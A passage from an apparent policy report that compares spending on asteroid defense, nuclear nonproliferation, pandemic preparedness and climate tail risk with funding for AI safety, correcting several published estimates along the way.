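5. She puts the cost at $3 billion, which she calls generous. Dividing by 4,080 gives about $735,000 per death prevented, which she reports as around $0.75 million.

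Jones uses a benchmark of $7.5 million for the same exercise, ten times as much. Chevalier concludes that American spending on asteroid defense is probably low by the government's own standard for valuing lives.

The first step contains a mistake that exaggerates the gap. City-killers make up about 40 percent of the 2.4 in a million, and step 4 treats each one that hits the United States as though it killed all 340 million Americans. They therefore account for 1,700 of the 4,080 expected deaths prevented. If each killed a million people instead, they would account for only five. Leaving city-killers out reduces the total to about 2,430 and raises the cost to about $1.2 million per death prevented.

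The remainder depends on three uncertain inputs. An impact that might end civilisation would not necessarily kill every American. Such impacts could be closer to once in three million years than once in 700,000. Chevalier calls the claim that NASA has halved the risk a "back-of-the envelope guess". It is especially doubtful for the largest asteroids, because DART moved a body about 150 metres across, far smaller than one that could threaten civilisation. Much of the money has also gone to a telescope that has not yet discovered anything.

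Ignoring the benefits after ten years biases the result in the other direction. Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk lasts as long as NASA keeps up its surveys. Over fifty years, the programme would prevent five times as many expected deaths as over ten. NASA projects a budget of about $80 million a year after the telescope is finished, so forty more years would add $3.2 billion to the cost.

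The table below starts from the corrected $1.2 million and changes one input at a time, without discounting later years.

| Assumption | Cost per expected American death prevented |
|---|---|
| Chevalier's original inputs | $0.7M |
| Only civilisation-threatening impacts count | $1.2M |
| Half of Americans die in such an impact | $2.5M |
| Such impacts come every 3 million years | $5.3M |
| NASA has cut the risk by a tenth, not a half | $6.2M |
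| Benefits and upkeep last fifty years | $0.5M |

No single change in assumptions raises the cost above $7.5 million per death prevented, but two together can. If an impact would kill half of Americans and such impacts happen every three million years, the cost is $10.6 million, and the United States may already have spent too much. Counting fifty years of benefits lowers that to $4.4 million. Spending looks low on most reasonable assumptions, but Chevalier's factor of ten is much less certain than the astronomy behind it.

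The calculation also measures the average return on past spending. Chevalier assumes constant returns to scale, which makes the marginal return equal to the average, but she acknowledges that actual returns to further spending may be lower. The case for more spending can be made without this assumption. On the corrected figures, removing the other half of the risk would prevent another 2,430 expected American deaths over ten years, worth about $18 billion at Jones's benchmark. Any plan that could do this for less than $18 billion would be worth its cost, and the NEO Surveyor mission costs $1.2 billion. However, nobody knows how much of the remaining risk a plan costing less than $18 billion could remove.

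### Who else pays

Chevalier estimates that NASA and ESA account for the vast majority of the world's spending on asteroid risk and that other countries are "not spending meaningfully at all", but she gives no figures for those countries. Japan is developing a spacecraft, DESTINY+, that could fly past Apophis on its way to another asteroid, so spending outside NASA and ESA is better described as very little than as nothing.

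Chevalier's comparison of Europe with the United States looks too favourable to Europe. She "generously" puts European spending at $193 million a year, which is about 43 cents for each of the European Union's roughly 450 million people, against 88 cents per American. Because Europe's output per head and its estimated VSL are both about half the American level, she concludes that the two are underspending to a similar degree. But her figure spreads Hera's $398 million cost over only about two years. ESA was already building the spacecraft in 2022 and it is still operating, so four years is a more realistic minimum. That lowers European spending to about $100 million a year, or a quarter of American spending per head. Europe also pays for other asteroid work, including a coordination centre and early funding for a second mission to Apophis, but Chevalier counts only the cost of Hera.

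Asteroid defense is a public good, partly because astronomers may not know where a small asteroid will land until shortly before it arrives. On the corrected figures, the American programme prevents about 58,600 expected deaths over ten years among the world's 8.2 billion people, at roughly $51,000 per death prevented. Only about 4 percent of the people saved would be American, so other countries receive most of the protection without paying for it.

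Chevalier's calculation counts only American lives, so free-riding does not explain why the United States spends so little. She suggests instead that people may think losing everyone is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or that they may struggle to judge very small probabilities. Indifference seems unlikely, since 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey said that asteroid monitoring should be a top priority for NASA, while 12 percent said the same of sending people to the Moon. Chevalier reports that 60 percent called it NASA's *highest* priority, which overstates the result, because people could choose more than one top priority. The answers also do not show how much tax anyone would pay for monitoring.

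The DART and Hera missions are evidence that countries can share the work. NASA paid for the impact and ESA for the inspection, and American scientists are taking part in Hera. Cooperation was probably easier because Hera also brought contracts to the countries that joined. Companies and institutions in 17 European countries contributed to it, and the largest funder, Germany, is home to OHB, which assembled the spacecraft's main instrument section. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse for AI, because a country that lets others pay for safety can also profit from building the technology, while no country profits from an approaching asteroid.

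## What governments spend on preventing nuclear war and proliferation

In fiscal 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration had $2.4 billion to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and prepare for nuclear terrorism, about eight times what NASA spent on planetary defense. It had another $19.3 billion for nuclear warheads. People disagree about whether warheads reduce the risk of war or add to it, a question that has no parallel in planetary defense.

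### The American budget

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, maintains U.S. nuclear warheads, supplies reactors to the Navy and runs most of the country's nonproliferation work, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and the materials used to make them. The White House requested $32.8 billion for NNSA for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The table below gives NNSA's four accounts, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

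| Millions of dollars | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House committee bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons Activities (warheads) | 19,293 | 20,378 | 27,441 | 22,069 |
| Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation | 2,396 | 2,367 | 2,390 | 2,085 |
| Naval Reactors | 1,946 | 2,134 | 2,394 | 2,394 |
| Federal salaries and expenses | 500 | 525 | 577 | 525 |
| **Total** | **24,135** | **25,404** | **32,802** | **27,072** |

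The 2026 column leaves out $3.9 billion that Congress gave NNSA in a separate 2025 law, all of it for weapons. NNSA planned to commit most of that money in 2026. The request would raise the weapons account by 35 percent over the regular 2026 budget, but by about 13 percent if the extra money is included in the 2026 total.

The 2026 amounts became law in January in the same act as NASA's budget, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). A stopgap law keeps 2027 spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, and by late November the Senate had passed none of the twelve regular spending bills (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)).

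The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May would cut the nonproliferation account by 12 percent from its 2026 level. The committee said it wanted "to reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States". The committee's Democrats object that the cut would leave Americans more vulnerable to nuclear threats. The Senate's draft would give NNSA as a whole more money than the House bill would, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. The firmest recent figure for nonproliferation is therefore the $2,367 million enacted for 2026.

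### What the nonproliferation account pays for

| Programme | Main work | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Detecting foreign weapons programmes and nuclear explosions | $809M | $819M |
| Counterterrorism and incident response | Emergency teams, tracing the origin of nuclear material | $531M | $686M |
| Global Material Security | Securing nuclear and radioactive material, catching smugglers | $525M | $391M |
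| Material Management and Minimization | Removing or replacing weapons-usable uranium and plutonium | $328M | $266M |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | Safeguards, export controls, treaty verification | $212M | $214M |
| Construction and pensions | | $11M | $14M |
| Unspent money from earlier years | | −$49M | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$2,367M** | **$2,390M** |

The White House's 2027 request would slightly reduce the money available for NNSA's programmes, although it looks like a small increase. In 2026 NNSA had $49 million left over from earlier years, which brought programme funding to $2,416 million, slightly more than the request. The split between programmes would change much more, with counterterrorism and incident response growing by 29 percent and everything else except pensions shrinking by a combined 10 percent.

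Global Material Security would lose the most, 26 percent. NNSA says the programme is still using money that Congress gave it in 2026 beyond what the White House requested. That could justify one year of lower funding. However, NNSA projects $398 million to $423 million a year for the programme from 2028 to 2031, far below its 2026 level, so the cut appears to be lasting.

Part of the cut to Material Management and Minimization is a transfer to the weapons account. For years NNSA had planned to dilute surplus weapons plutonium and dispose of it. The president halted most of that work in May 2025, and NNSA is now moving the disposal equipment to a plant that will make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, for new weapons.

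The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists what NNSA intends to do with the rest. NNSA plans to ship equipment to Norway to dilute the country's remaining highly enriched uranium, build satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and carry out roughly 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications. It also plans to replace medical and industrial devices that contain caesium or cobalt, which terrorists could use to spread radioactive contamination.

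Much of this work targets disasters far smaller than the catastrophic risks defined earlier. Caesium from a hospital machine could contaminate part of a city, and a single terrorist nuclear bomb could destroy one, but neither would kill a large part of humanity. Treaty verification, which is only part of a $214 million programme, and some of the detection research come closest to preventing war between nuclear powers. Some spending also has a commercial purpose. For example, Material Management and Minimization plans to produce up to 1.5 tonnes of uranium fuel for a new generation of reactors.

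If nonproliferation spending were counted as strictly as AI safety spending is under the narrow definition, the total might be well below $2.4 billion. The argument for counting all of it is that small nuclear events can lead to large ones. Every new nuclear state creates new pairs of rivals that could fight. A nuclear bomb of unknown origin in a capital city could also start a war, which is one reason to fund scientists who can trace where the material came from.

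### Other public programmes

Three other publicly funded programmes belong in the total:

- The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program began by helping former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. It now also works on biological threats, so counting its whole budget as nuclear and again under pandemics would count some money twice.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses.
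- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization operates a worldwide network of sensors that listens for test explosions, although the treaty itself has never come into force.

In the early 2020s, each of the three cost roughly $100 million to $400 million a year, counting only safeguards for the IAEA. These are order-of-magnitude figures, not 2026 budgets. Together they would probably raise the nuclear total from $2.4 billion to about $3 billion. That total omits private foundation grants and what countries other than the United States spend on their own nonproliferation work.

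### Whether weapons spending reduces risk

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the total U.S. request for nuclear weapons at $98 billion. The Pentagon would get $71 billion for the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry warheads, and the Department of Energy would get $27.4 billion for the warheads. The table below starts with the nonproliferation account and adds these sums in stages.

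| What counts as reducing nuclear risk | 2027 request | Multiple of the smallest count |
|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation and counterterrorism | $2.4B | 1 |
| + guarding, moving and dismantling warheads | $4.4B | 1.8 |
| + all other work on warheads | $29.8B | 12 |
| + the Pentagon's nuclear forces | $101B | 42 |

People on both sides of the argument about deterrence should accept the $4.4 billion count. NNSA's weapons account includes $1.3 billion for security at its sites, $587 million for transporting warheads and materials under guard, and $91 million for dismantling old warheads. As long as the weapons exist, protecting them from theft reduces risk, whether or not the weapons deter anyone.

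The argument for counting the rest is that a government will not launch a nuclear attack if it expects a devastating one in return. The Department of Energy calls the stockpile "a critical element of strategic deterrence" but adds that it "is not enough on its own" against rogue states and terrorists. The department presents nonproliferation and safeguards as further parts of deterrence, which would make the whole $101 billion one programme of protection. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war, which is some evidence that deterrence works. But there is only one history to observe, and luck or other causes could also explain the peace.

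The opposing argument is that new weapons give rivals a reason to build more of their own. Weapons that could destroy a rival's missiles before launch also give that rival a reason to fire early in a crisis, perhaps on a false alarm. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) describes plans that critics could cite, though it does not argue that they make war more likely. NNSA wants $499 million for a programme to design and prototype weapons faster, and $100 million for early work on three new designs, one of them probably a bomb for destroying underground bunkers. Its current goal is to make 80 plutonium pits a year, but a draft environmental study covers up to 205.

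The Federation of American Scientists' *DOE's FY27 Budget Request* lists the increase for weapons under "the ugly" parts of the request, though mostly because of the cost. Critics could make a better argument from the Department of Energy's own view that the growth of the Russian and Chinese arsenals threatens the United States, since officials in Moscow and Beijing presumably see the growth of the American arsenal in the same way. If the critics are right, the United States would spend a total of $2.4 billion on reducing the risk and about 40 times as much on increasing it.

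These positions are closer than they look from the totals, because the case for deterrence is mostly about the existing arsenal. Someone can believe that today's warheads prevent war and still doubt that spending another $7 billion a year would make war any less likely. About half of the requested increase is for production, mainly factories and materials for making warheads. That money could lower the risk, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on how rival governments respond, which can't be determined from budget documents.

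The nonproliferation account is the better figure for comparisons with other catastrophes, because few people doubt that it is meant to reduce risk. Comparisons that use it should give the weapons total alongside it. The $101 billion also includes some spending with little connection to nuclear war, since the Pentagon's nuclear programmes include bombers that carry conventional weapons too.

### Set beside AI safety

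The 2025 nonproliferation budget of $2,396 million was about 3.7 times the narrow AI safety total excluding companies ($656 million), and more than 20 times the government portion of that total. Both ratios understate the nuclear effort because they compare one country's budget with AI safety money from several countries.

The first gap could narrow quickly. If donors give as much in 2026 as forecasts suggest, AI safety will receive about $1.85 billion, excluding spending by AI companies, and the American nonproliferation account will be less than a third larger than that.

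Annual budgets also don't show what earlier spending built. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the treaty that commits most countries not to acquire nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970. NNSA's contractors employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and other sites. The nonproliferation programmes use expertise and buildings that the weapons account largely pays for, so $2.4 billion buys more than it would if NNSA had to start from nothing. An AI safety budget of the same size would first have to go towards training people and creating institutions, so it would probably achieve less in its early years.

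Capacity built with earlier budgets can also decline without showing up in current spending. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the entire Department of Energy lost 3,050 federal employees in 2025, and expects that the most qualified are unlikely to return. In April 2026, members of a Senate committee asked NNSA about cuts to its nonproliferation staff, although its nonproliferation account had fallen by only about 1 percent between 2025 and 2026.

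### Where nuclear controls have a counterpart in AI

Some American nonproliferation money already goes to work on AI. The Department of Energy plans to keep nuclear experts who can evaluate the most advanced AI models for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. This work could fairly be counted as either nuclear security or AI safety spending, but not both.

Export control is a closer parallel. The officials who review sales of nuclear technology also help write and apply controls on semiconductors and the machines that make them. Like uranium, chips are physical goods that officials can track, and developers need many of them to train powerful models. But the department's stated aim is to protect American technology and industry from foreign competitors as well as from countries seeking weapons, so only part of this work is about safety.

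The House committee's report on the 2027 bill also encourages NNSA to share its laboratories' knowledge of tamper-resistant systems with makers of AI hardware, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nuclear inspectors use equipment that resists or reveals tampering because they have to trust instruments they leave in other countries' plants. Similar hardware might one day let outsiders check how a company uses its chips.

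The IAEA's central method has no counterpart for AI models. Its inspectors compare the nuclear material that a country declares with what they find, so diverted uranium leaves a shortfall. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so counting models would not reveal the theft.

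## What is spent on preparing for pandemics

Congress gave four American health agencies $6.7 billion in fiscal 2025 for medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs and tests needed in an epidemic or after an attack. That is nearly three times the American nonproliferation budget for the same year, and about ten times what donors and government institutes gave to AI safety under the narrow definition. Most of the money goes to preparing for natural diseases and building general capacity, with only a small part for engineered pathogens, which Ord and others regard as a much greater threat to human survival than natural ones.

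### The main budgets

The American figures come from ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the federal agency that prepares for health emergencies. It runs the national stockpile of emergency medicines and BARDA, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to take promising vaccines and drugs through late trials and into production.

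| Programme | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| US medical countermeasures, four agencies | $6,681M | Fiscal 2025, enacted |
| BARDA (part of the line above) | $2,148M | Fiscal 2025, enacted |
| BARDA | $1,783M | Fiscal 2026, White House request |
| US global health security aid | $616M | Fiscal 2026, enacted |
| CEPI | $3,600M | Five-year target from 2027; $1,100M secured |
| Pandemic Fund | $855M | Grants awarded in 2023 and 2024 together |
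| WHO emergency contingency fund | $55.5M | Paid out in 2024 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | $1.4M | Yearly budget, as Ord gave it in 2020 |

These amounts cover different periods, and they overlap because American aid supports some of the international funds, so adding them up would be misleading. The first line leaves out the Pentagon's own countermeasures and emergency money.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against diseases such as Ebola and Nipah. It wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a dangerous new virus. According to fundsforNGOs, a news site for charities, CEPI's plan would cost $3.6 billion over five years, or $720 million a year. CEPI had secured $1.1 billion by February 2026, enough for $220 million a year.

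The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) covers the fund's finances up to May 2025. The fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, including $700 million from the United States. It was seeking another $2 billion over the next two fiscal years and had pledges for half of that, including $667 million from the United States. If the United States did not pay, about $333 million in pledges would remain.

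The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a contingency fund to pay for the first days of an outbreak response. The fund paid out $55.5 million in 2024 and took in $22 million. Health Policy Watch's *Mandates or Markets* reported that the WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove called the fund "dangerously low" during the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

The American countermeasure budget would be more than 2,000 times that of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, even if the unit's budget has doubled since Ord wrote.

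### Cuts and requests since 2025

For 2026, the White House requested 17 percent less for BARDA than Congress had provided in 2025, and 23 percent less for the stockpile. These were part of wider proposed cuts that Congress largely ignored. The health spending law of February 2026 gave the Department of Health and Human Services 0.2 percent more than in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. BARDA therefore probably received more than the $1.8 billion often given as its current budget, though the department's total does not show BARDA's exact share.

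ASPR's tables still use the budget request for 2026, and they understate the cut it proposed. The four agencies' total is $6.7 billion in both 2025 and 2026, but the 2026 total includes $1.695 billion for pandemic preparedness at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a line that was zero in 2025. In its notes on method, ASPR describes that sum as a professional judgement of what the work needs. Without it, the 2026 total is about $5.0 billion, a quarter less than in 2025.

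None of the bills for fiscal 2027 is law. The House Appropriations Committee says its bill would add $105 million for medical countermeasures. The same bill would cut $237 million from a programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, and ASPR's overall budget would fall by $44 million, according to R&D World.

Aid to other countries is less secure. The United States provided $615.6 million for global health security in 2026, but neither the White House's 2027 request nor the House bill specifies an amount, and the House bill would end American funding for the WHO (KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State* (2026)). The Senate's version, released on 16 November, would keep the amount flat, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026). France, Germany and Britain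 have also cut their aid budgets or announced cuts, the Independent Panel reports.

### How large the stated needs are

ASPR estimates that the four agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. If funding stays at the level requested for 2026, they will get $33.5 billion less.

The $66.9 billion includes the $13.4 billion in ASPR's columns for 2025 and 2026, so the estimate of need is the remaining $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029. That is about $17.8 billion a year, or 2.7 times the 2025 budget. BARDA accounts for 83 percent of the gap, and its budget would have to rise from $1.8 billion to $13.7 billion in a single year.

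The problems with the 2026 figures affect the $33.5 billion gap less than one might expect. The gap is the same if all four agencies stay at their enacted 2025 budgets for five years, because the extra NIH money in the 2026 column happens to offset the cuts elsewhere.

Some press coverage confused this estimate with a budget request. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* (2026), from CIDRAP, a research and news centre at the University of Minnesota, called it a proposed budget and said flat funding would fall short of what the agencies had "requested". ASPR states that the estimate does not replace the president's request. CIDRAP also reported that funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would be 388 percent higher than under flat funding. ASPR's tables show an increase of 90 percent, from $1,230 million under flat funding to $2,335 million.

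International estimates are larger and less precise. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, has called for an additional $10 billion to $15 billion a year in international finance, plus $50 billion to $100 billion that could flow quickly once a pandemic starts. The National Academy of Medicine's *High-Level Summary of Recommendations and Enabling Actions* recommends at least $15 billion a year in international finance. It also recommends that each country spend 0.1 to 0.2 percent of its GDP on preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics, and that richer countries put 0.5 to 1 percent of their defence budgets into biosecurity.

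For the United States, the benchmark of 0.1 to 0.2 percent of GDP is roughly $29 billion to $58 billion a year. The $6.7 billion for countermeasures is about 0.02 percent of GDP. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark also covers things like local health departments and disease surveillance, and nobody has a reliable total for those. The academy acknowledges that data on this spending are scarce and wants an annual tracker to collect them.

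### Why a need is not an optimum

ASPR's figure is the sum of cost estimates for BARDA, the stockpile and NIH. BARDA assumed enough money to address every threat that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared a danger to national security, and to meet the government's goals for pandemic influenza. For the stockpile, ASPR counted the cost of replacing expiring medicines and taking over products that BARDA had paid for, but not the full cost of holding every product in the quantity the government says it needs. NIH mostly adjusted its existing spending for inflation.

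No one in this process multiplies the chance of a threat by the harm it would do, or asks whether the last billion dollars would do more good elsewhere. ASPR says it set the need "without regard to competing priorities". A needs estimate covers everything on the list, whereas an optimal budget would grow only until another dollar would do as much good in its next best use.

The estimated need, meaning the total cost of a list of preparations, can be higher or lower than the best budget. Suppose the list has a $1 billion vaccine stockpile for a disease that is quite likely to spread and a $9 billion stockpile for one that almost certainly never will. The need is $10 billion, but the best budget may be $1 billion. If something missing from the list, such as filtering the air in public buildings, would do more good than either stockpile, the best budget may be higher than $10 billion.

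The people who write these estimates also work for the agencies that would receive the money, which is a reason to suspect that the estimates are too high. But ASPR lowered its earlier estimates for anthrax, smallpox and Ebola products because they did not match what Congress has historically provided or what manufacturers can make, not because of any change in the danger. The total therefore combines what ASPR wants with what it expects to be politically possible. Prashant Yadav, a global health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan and that the government will have to make "tough choices" if Congress provides less. ASPR names respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as its top priorities, but the total does not show what Congress should buy first with a smaller sum.

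The international benchmarks have a similar weakness because the academy based its percentages partly on what countries have spent in the past. They help show which governments lag behind others, but they are much less useful for judging whether a government that meets them has spent enough.

### The share for engineered pathogens

Natural and engineered pandemics need separate treatment because Ord's estimates of their risks are so far apart. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Humanity has survived natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas someone designing a pathogen could try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. Even if Ord's engineered figure were 30 times too high, the risk would still be about ten times the natural one.

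None of the agencies has a budget line specifically for engineered pathogens, but ASPR publishes each agency's spending by threat. Adding up those lines for 2025 gives the following split.

| Purpose | 2025 budget | Share of 2025 budget | Share of five-year need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed agents of deliberate attack | $935M | 14% | 11% |
| Emerging diseases, influenza, drug resistance | $2,098M | 31% | 32% |
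| Tools for many or unknown threats | $1,265M | 19% | 34% |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear | $566M | 8% | 5% |
| Staff, storage, regulation and other research | $1,816M | 27% | 18% |

The first row comes closest to showing the money for engineered pandemics, but it overstates the amount. It includes anthrax and botulism, which do not normally spread from person to person, so an attack with either could kill many people without starting a pandemic. ASPR also puts Ebola and Marburg in this row, although both cause natural outbreaks. Without Ebola and Marburg, the share falls to 9 percent.

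Smallpox is the most relevant disease on the list. It is contagious and no longer circulates in nature, so a new outbreak would have to start with a laboratory accident or an attack. It received $283 million in 2025, or 4 percent of the total.

The third row covers tests that can identify an unknown virus and vaccine designs that factories can quickly adapt. These would help against an engineered pathogen, even though the agencies also want them for natural ones. Counting all of that row along with the first raises the share to about a third. The identifiable share is therefore between 4 percent and 33 percent, depending on how much of the spending on these general tools is counted.

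ASPR sees the greatest shortage in countermeasures that do not target a particular threat. BARDA's budget for these was $87 million in 2025, and the White House requested $43 million for 2026. ASPR puts the need for 2027 at $4,861 million.

All of these budget lines pay for defence after a pathogen has begun to spread. Work to stop people from making one, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, securing laboratories and enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, is funded outside the countermeasure budget. Britain's £165 million biosecurity initiative may partly fund this work.

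Funding for listed agents of attack was 1.4 times the $656 million that donors and government institutes gave to AI safety in 2025, and funding for smallpox was less than half that amount. The $656 million is AI safety's narrow total, which counts only work on catastrophic risk, so the smaller biological figures are the fairer comparison.

### Spending after COVID-19

COVID-19 caused about 28 million excess deaths, by the estimate the Independent Panel uses. Congress responded in 2020 and 2021 with roughly $4.6 trillion, nearly 700 times the 2025 countermeasure budget. Most of the money supported households, businesses and local governments, and it was mainly a response to harm already under way. The size of the losses has since become evidence for how much a society might pay to avoid the next catastrophe.

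The United States began cutting back its pandemic spending within a few years. A March 2024 spending package took back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 money, possibly including funds for tracking new variants and tracing contacts, Axios (2024) reported, but raised the stockpile's budget by $15 million. By fiscal 2026, the bill that funds the American health agencies generally contained no emergency money, according to the Congressional Research Service.

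Some of this decline is reasonable. Emergency money pays for tests and hospital care that a country no longer needs once the emergency ends, so taking back what is left does not necessarily make the next pandemic worse. Regular budgets are better evidence of what governments learned. ASPR says its regular budget has never been enough to meet all its requirements. The NIH lines for coronaviruses came to $177 million in 2025 and $112 million in the 2026 column, and BARDA has no separate line for them. Some coronavirus work is funded under the general tools, but these sums hardly suggest that governments are preparing too much for another coronavirus pandemic.

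The COVID-19 pandemic led to the creation of the Pandemic Fund in 2022, and the race for vaccines led CEPI to set its 100-day goal for developing new ones. Both now depend on pledges that governments may not keep or renew.

This record counts against part of Ord's explanation for low spending. He thinks people neglect existential risks mainly because they doubt the threats are real. COVID-19 made it hard to doubt that a pandemic can kill millions, but support for preparedness still faded. People may have concluded that they had already survived the worst, or they may have grown tired of the subject. The Independent Panel also points to the distrust and political division that COVID-19 left behind, which could make spending on preparedness harder to defend than it was before the pandemic.

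## What is spent on the worst climate outcomes

The world put more than $2 trillion into clean energy in 2025, over 3,000 times the $656 million that donors and government institutes gave to AI safety. Very little of the clean energy money went to work aimed mainly at climate tail risk, the small chance of far worse warming or damage than the central forecast. That work gets roughly $100 million a year, about a sixth of the AI safety total.

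### Where the trillions go

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard estimates of energy investment. Its 2025 *World Energy Investment* report put that year's clean energy investment at about $2.2 trillion, twice the amount going to oil, gas and coal. This total covers renewables, nuclear power, grids, storage, low-emission fuels, efficiency and electrification. *World Energy Investment 2026* gives the same figure for 2026, up 4 to 7 percent from 2025, so the 2025 total was probably closer to $2.1 trillion.

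Most of this money is invested for a financial return, not set aside to prevent harm. The owners of a solar farm expect to profit from its electricity, and a utility that builds a power line expects customers to pay for it. Philanthropy is a better comparison because donors get no financial return. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* cites an estimate that donors gave about $15 billion to cutting emissions in 2024.

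SRM360 tracks funding for solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), which means reflecting some sunlight away from Earth to cool it. The best-known proposal is to spray particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where particles from large volcanic eruptions also cool the planet. The field received about $44 million a year from 2021 to 2025, which is 0.3 percent of what donors gave to cutting emissions and about 0.002 percent of clean energy investment.

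The University of Sussex's *Thirty years of climate research funding* (2022) describes a sample of 1,000 research projects from 1990 to 2020, with a combined budget of $2.27 billion. Research on stratospheric particles received 0.2 percent of the money, or about $4.5 million over thirty years. The sample contains too many British projects to represent the whole world, but the share is so small that a better sample would probably also show very little spending.

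### Work on the tail itself

Solar geoengineering is only one kind of tail work. Another is watching for tipping points, which are abrupt, self-reinforcing changes such as the collapse of an ocean current. The largest programmes with published budgets are these:

| Programme | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering, all known funders | $214M | Total for 2021–2025 |
| ARIA, Forecasting Tipping Points | £114M | Whole programme, launched in 2025 |
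| ARIA, Exploring Climate Cooling | £56.8M | Whole programme, partly included in the first line |
| EU call on detecting solar geoengineering | €35M | Tender opened in October 2026 |
| Arctic Stabilization Initiative | $6.5M | Raised from donors |

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that funds ambitious research. It wants a working system by 2030 that warns of changes in the North Atlantic subpolar gyre, a large rotating current that influences Europe's climate, according to ARIA's *Forecasting Tipping Points*. The plan combines cheap ocean sensors with physical and AI models. The programme's budget is £114 million, or about $30 million a year over five years. It was originally £81 million, when the programme also covered the Greenland ice sheet. ARIA has yet to award part of the money, because applications for the second phase close on 2 December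 2026.

The other ARIA programme funds 22 teams studying whether methods of cooling the climate could ever be feasible, safe and governable. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A bold research initiative to stabilize the Arctic* introduces the initiative in the last row, which is also at the research stage.

Spending on two other kinds of work on extreme climate outcomes is harder to estimate. Research on how societies would cope with four or more degrees of warming is usually part of general climate science, with no budget line of its own. Work on feeding people after a global shock, for example by growing crops that tolerate cold and dim light, would also help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, so counting it only as climate spending would be arbitrary.

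Average spending on solar geoengineering plus ARIA's tipping-point programme comes to about $75 million a year. The estimate of $100 million allows for the smaller programmes and for some work missing from the trackers. It is rough, and it mixes spending up to 2025 with budgets that run to 2030.

### How much of the mainstream money belongs to the tail

Leaving out all mainstream climate finance makes the worst climate outcomes look more neglected than they are. Cutting emissions reduces the chance of extreme warming as well as the expected amount of warming, and ARIA calls decarbonisation the only sustainable way to reduce the risk of tipping points. Some of the money spent on cutting emissions is therefore spending on the worst outcomes, but it is hard to know how much.

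A simplified example shows roughly how much of the benefit of cutting emissions comes from the worst outcomes. Suppose the world has already warmed by 1.5 degrees Celsius and will probably reach 3 degrees on current policies, with a 5 percent chance of reaching 5 degrees because the climate reacts more strongly than expected. Emission cuts that halve the remaining warming would lower the likely outcome to 2.25 degrees and the bad one to 3.25. If harm rises with the square of warming, about 16 percent of the expected benefit of the cuts comes from the 5 percent chance of the bad outcome.

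On these numbers, 16 percent of the money spent to cut emissions could count as spending on the worst outcomes. The share of clean energy investment that counts would be much lower, because investors would have made much of it for profit anyway. If concern about the climate explains a tenth of that investment, the share falls to 1.6 percent. Both the 16 percent and the tenth depend on invented inputs, so trying several shares makes more sense than defending one. The same question of what would have been spent anyway arises when AI companies pay for safety work that improves their products.

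The table adds 0, 1 or 10 percent of the mainstream money to the $100 million of direct tail work.

| Share credited to the tail | Tail total, using clean energy investment ($2.2T) | Tail total, using climate philanthropy ($15B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.1B | $0.1B |
| 1% | $22.1B | $0.25B |
| 10% | $220.1B | $1.6B |

Climate tail risk gets either less money than AI safety or far more, depending on what kind of broader spending is credited to it and how much. If only direct spending counts, it gets about a sixth as much as AI safety. Adding 1 percent of clean energy investment raises that to 34 times as much, while adding 1 percent of philanthropy instead leaves it well under half. Crediting one dollar in every 22,000 of clean energy investment would double the direct total.

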